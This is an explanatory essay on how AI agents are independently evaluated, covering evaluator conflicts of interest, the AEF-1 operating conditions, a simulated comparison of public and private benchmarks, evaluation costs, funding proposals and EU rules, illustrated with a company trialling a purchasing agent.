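A purchasing manager who chose an agent might not be the best person to evaluate it. The agent's developer has a similar conflict of interest, and hiring an outside evaluator does not necessarily remove it. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong et al., 2026) maps the relations between AI developers, evaluators, users, regulators, funders and the media. Funders can worsen these conflicts by giving money to whoever scores highest, which makes a good score more valuable and a critical evaluator less welcome.

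In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions for independent evaluation. The forum calls itself a network of independent organisations that work in the public interest, according to Transluce's launch announcement, *AI Evaluator Forum*. Its founding members include METR, Transluce and the research institute RAND. According to Dave and colleagues, AEF-1 covers access to models, pay that depends on the outcome, and recusal over conflicts of interest.

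Evaluators of the purchasing agent would need access to the logs and the clerk as well as the model. An evaluator who earned a bonus if the company bought the agent would have a reason to overlook missed errors, and one who owned shares in the developer should not do the evaluation. The evaluators wrote these conditions for themselves, but the European AI Office, which oversees the rules for general-purpose AI models, has endorsed key provisions.

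An independent evaluator can still design a poor test, even if it keeps the questions secret so that developers cannot tune their models to them. Dave and colleagues compared public and private tests in a simulation of the AI market, in which language models played developers, funders and a regulator. Moving from public to private tests narrowed the gap between scores and users' satisfaction on ten of 13 benchmarks but widened it on three. One of the three tested clinical reasoning, and its private version gave more weight to general reasoning and less to medical knowledge. The simulated models were better at reasoning, so their scores rose although they served users no better. The researchers chose how the private tests differed from the public ones, and they treat the result as a hypothesis to check on real benchmarks.

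Safety institutions in other industries have had more time to correct what they measure. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* describes how the car industry first focused on drivers' mistakes and responded with driver education and licences. When deaths continued to rise, the focus shifted to seatbelts and car design, and later, in Europe, to the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. The US created a national road safety agency that could enforce standards and monitor compliance, and by the agency's own estimate, car safety measures saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012. An evaluator of AI agents might similarly start by counting a clerk's mistakes and then assess the approval screen, the workload and the effect on suppliers.

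Evaluation is expensive. In 2022, one run of the benchmark suite HELM on 30 models cost $38,000 in fees for commercial models and used 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips for the others. In field studies, researchers also have to pay participants. At METR's rate of $50 an hour, 800 tasks that took two hours each would cost $80,000 before anyone analysed the results, and researchers might need to repeat the study after the next model update.

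Tabassi and colleagues doubt that grants alone can sustain independent evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* also calls philanthropic money too unpredictable and proposes that leading AI companies pay into a common fund. This would be better than each developer hiring its own evaluator, because no single company could withdraw the money after a bad result. But the evaluators would still depend on the industry's money, so the companies should not control who receives grants or what the evaluators may publish.

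Current legal requirements mostly concern the developers of powerful models. Dave and colleagues note that the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them under standardised protocols. The rules for outside evaluators are still being developed. In June 2026 the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to an online workshop on how independent and qualified such evaluators must be.

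An evaluation of the underlying model would not measure how many wrong orders the purchasing company's clerk misses, so the company would have to pay for that measurement itself. It could use its internal auditors, as long as they did not report to the purchasing manager. Before the trial, the company and the auditors could agree on what to measure and what result would make the company stop using the agent.
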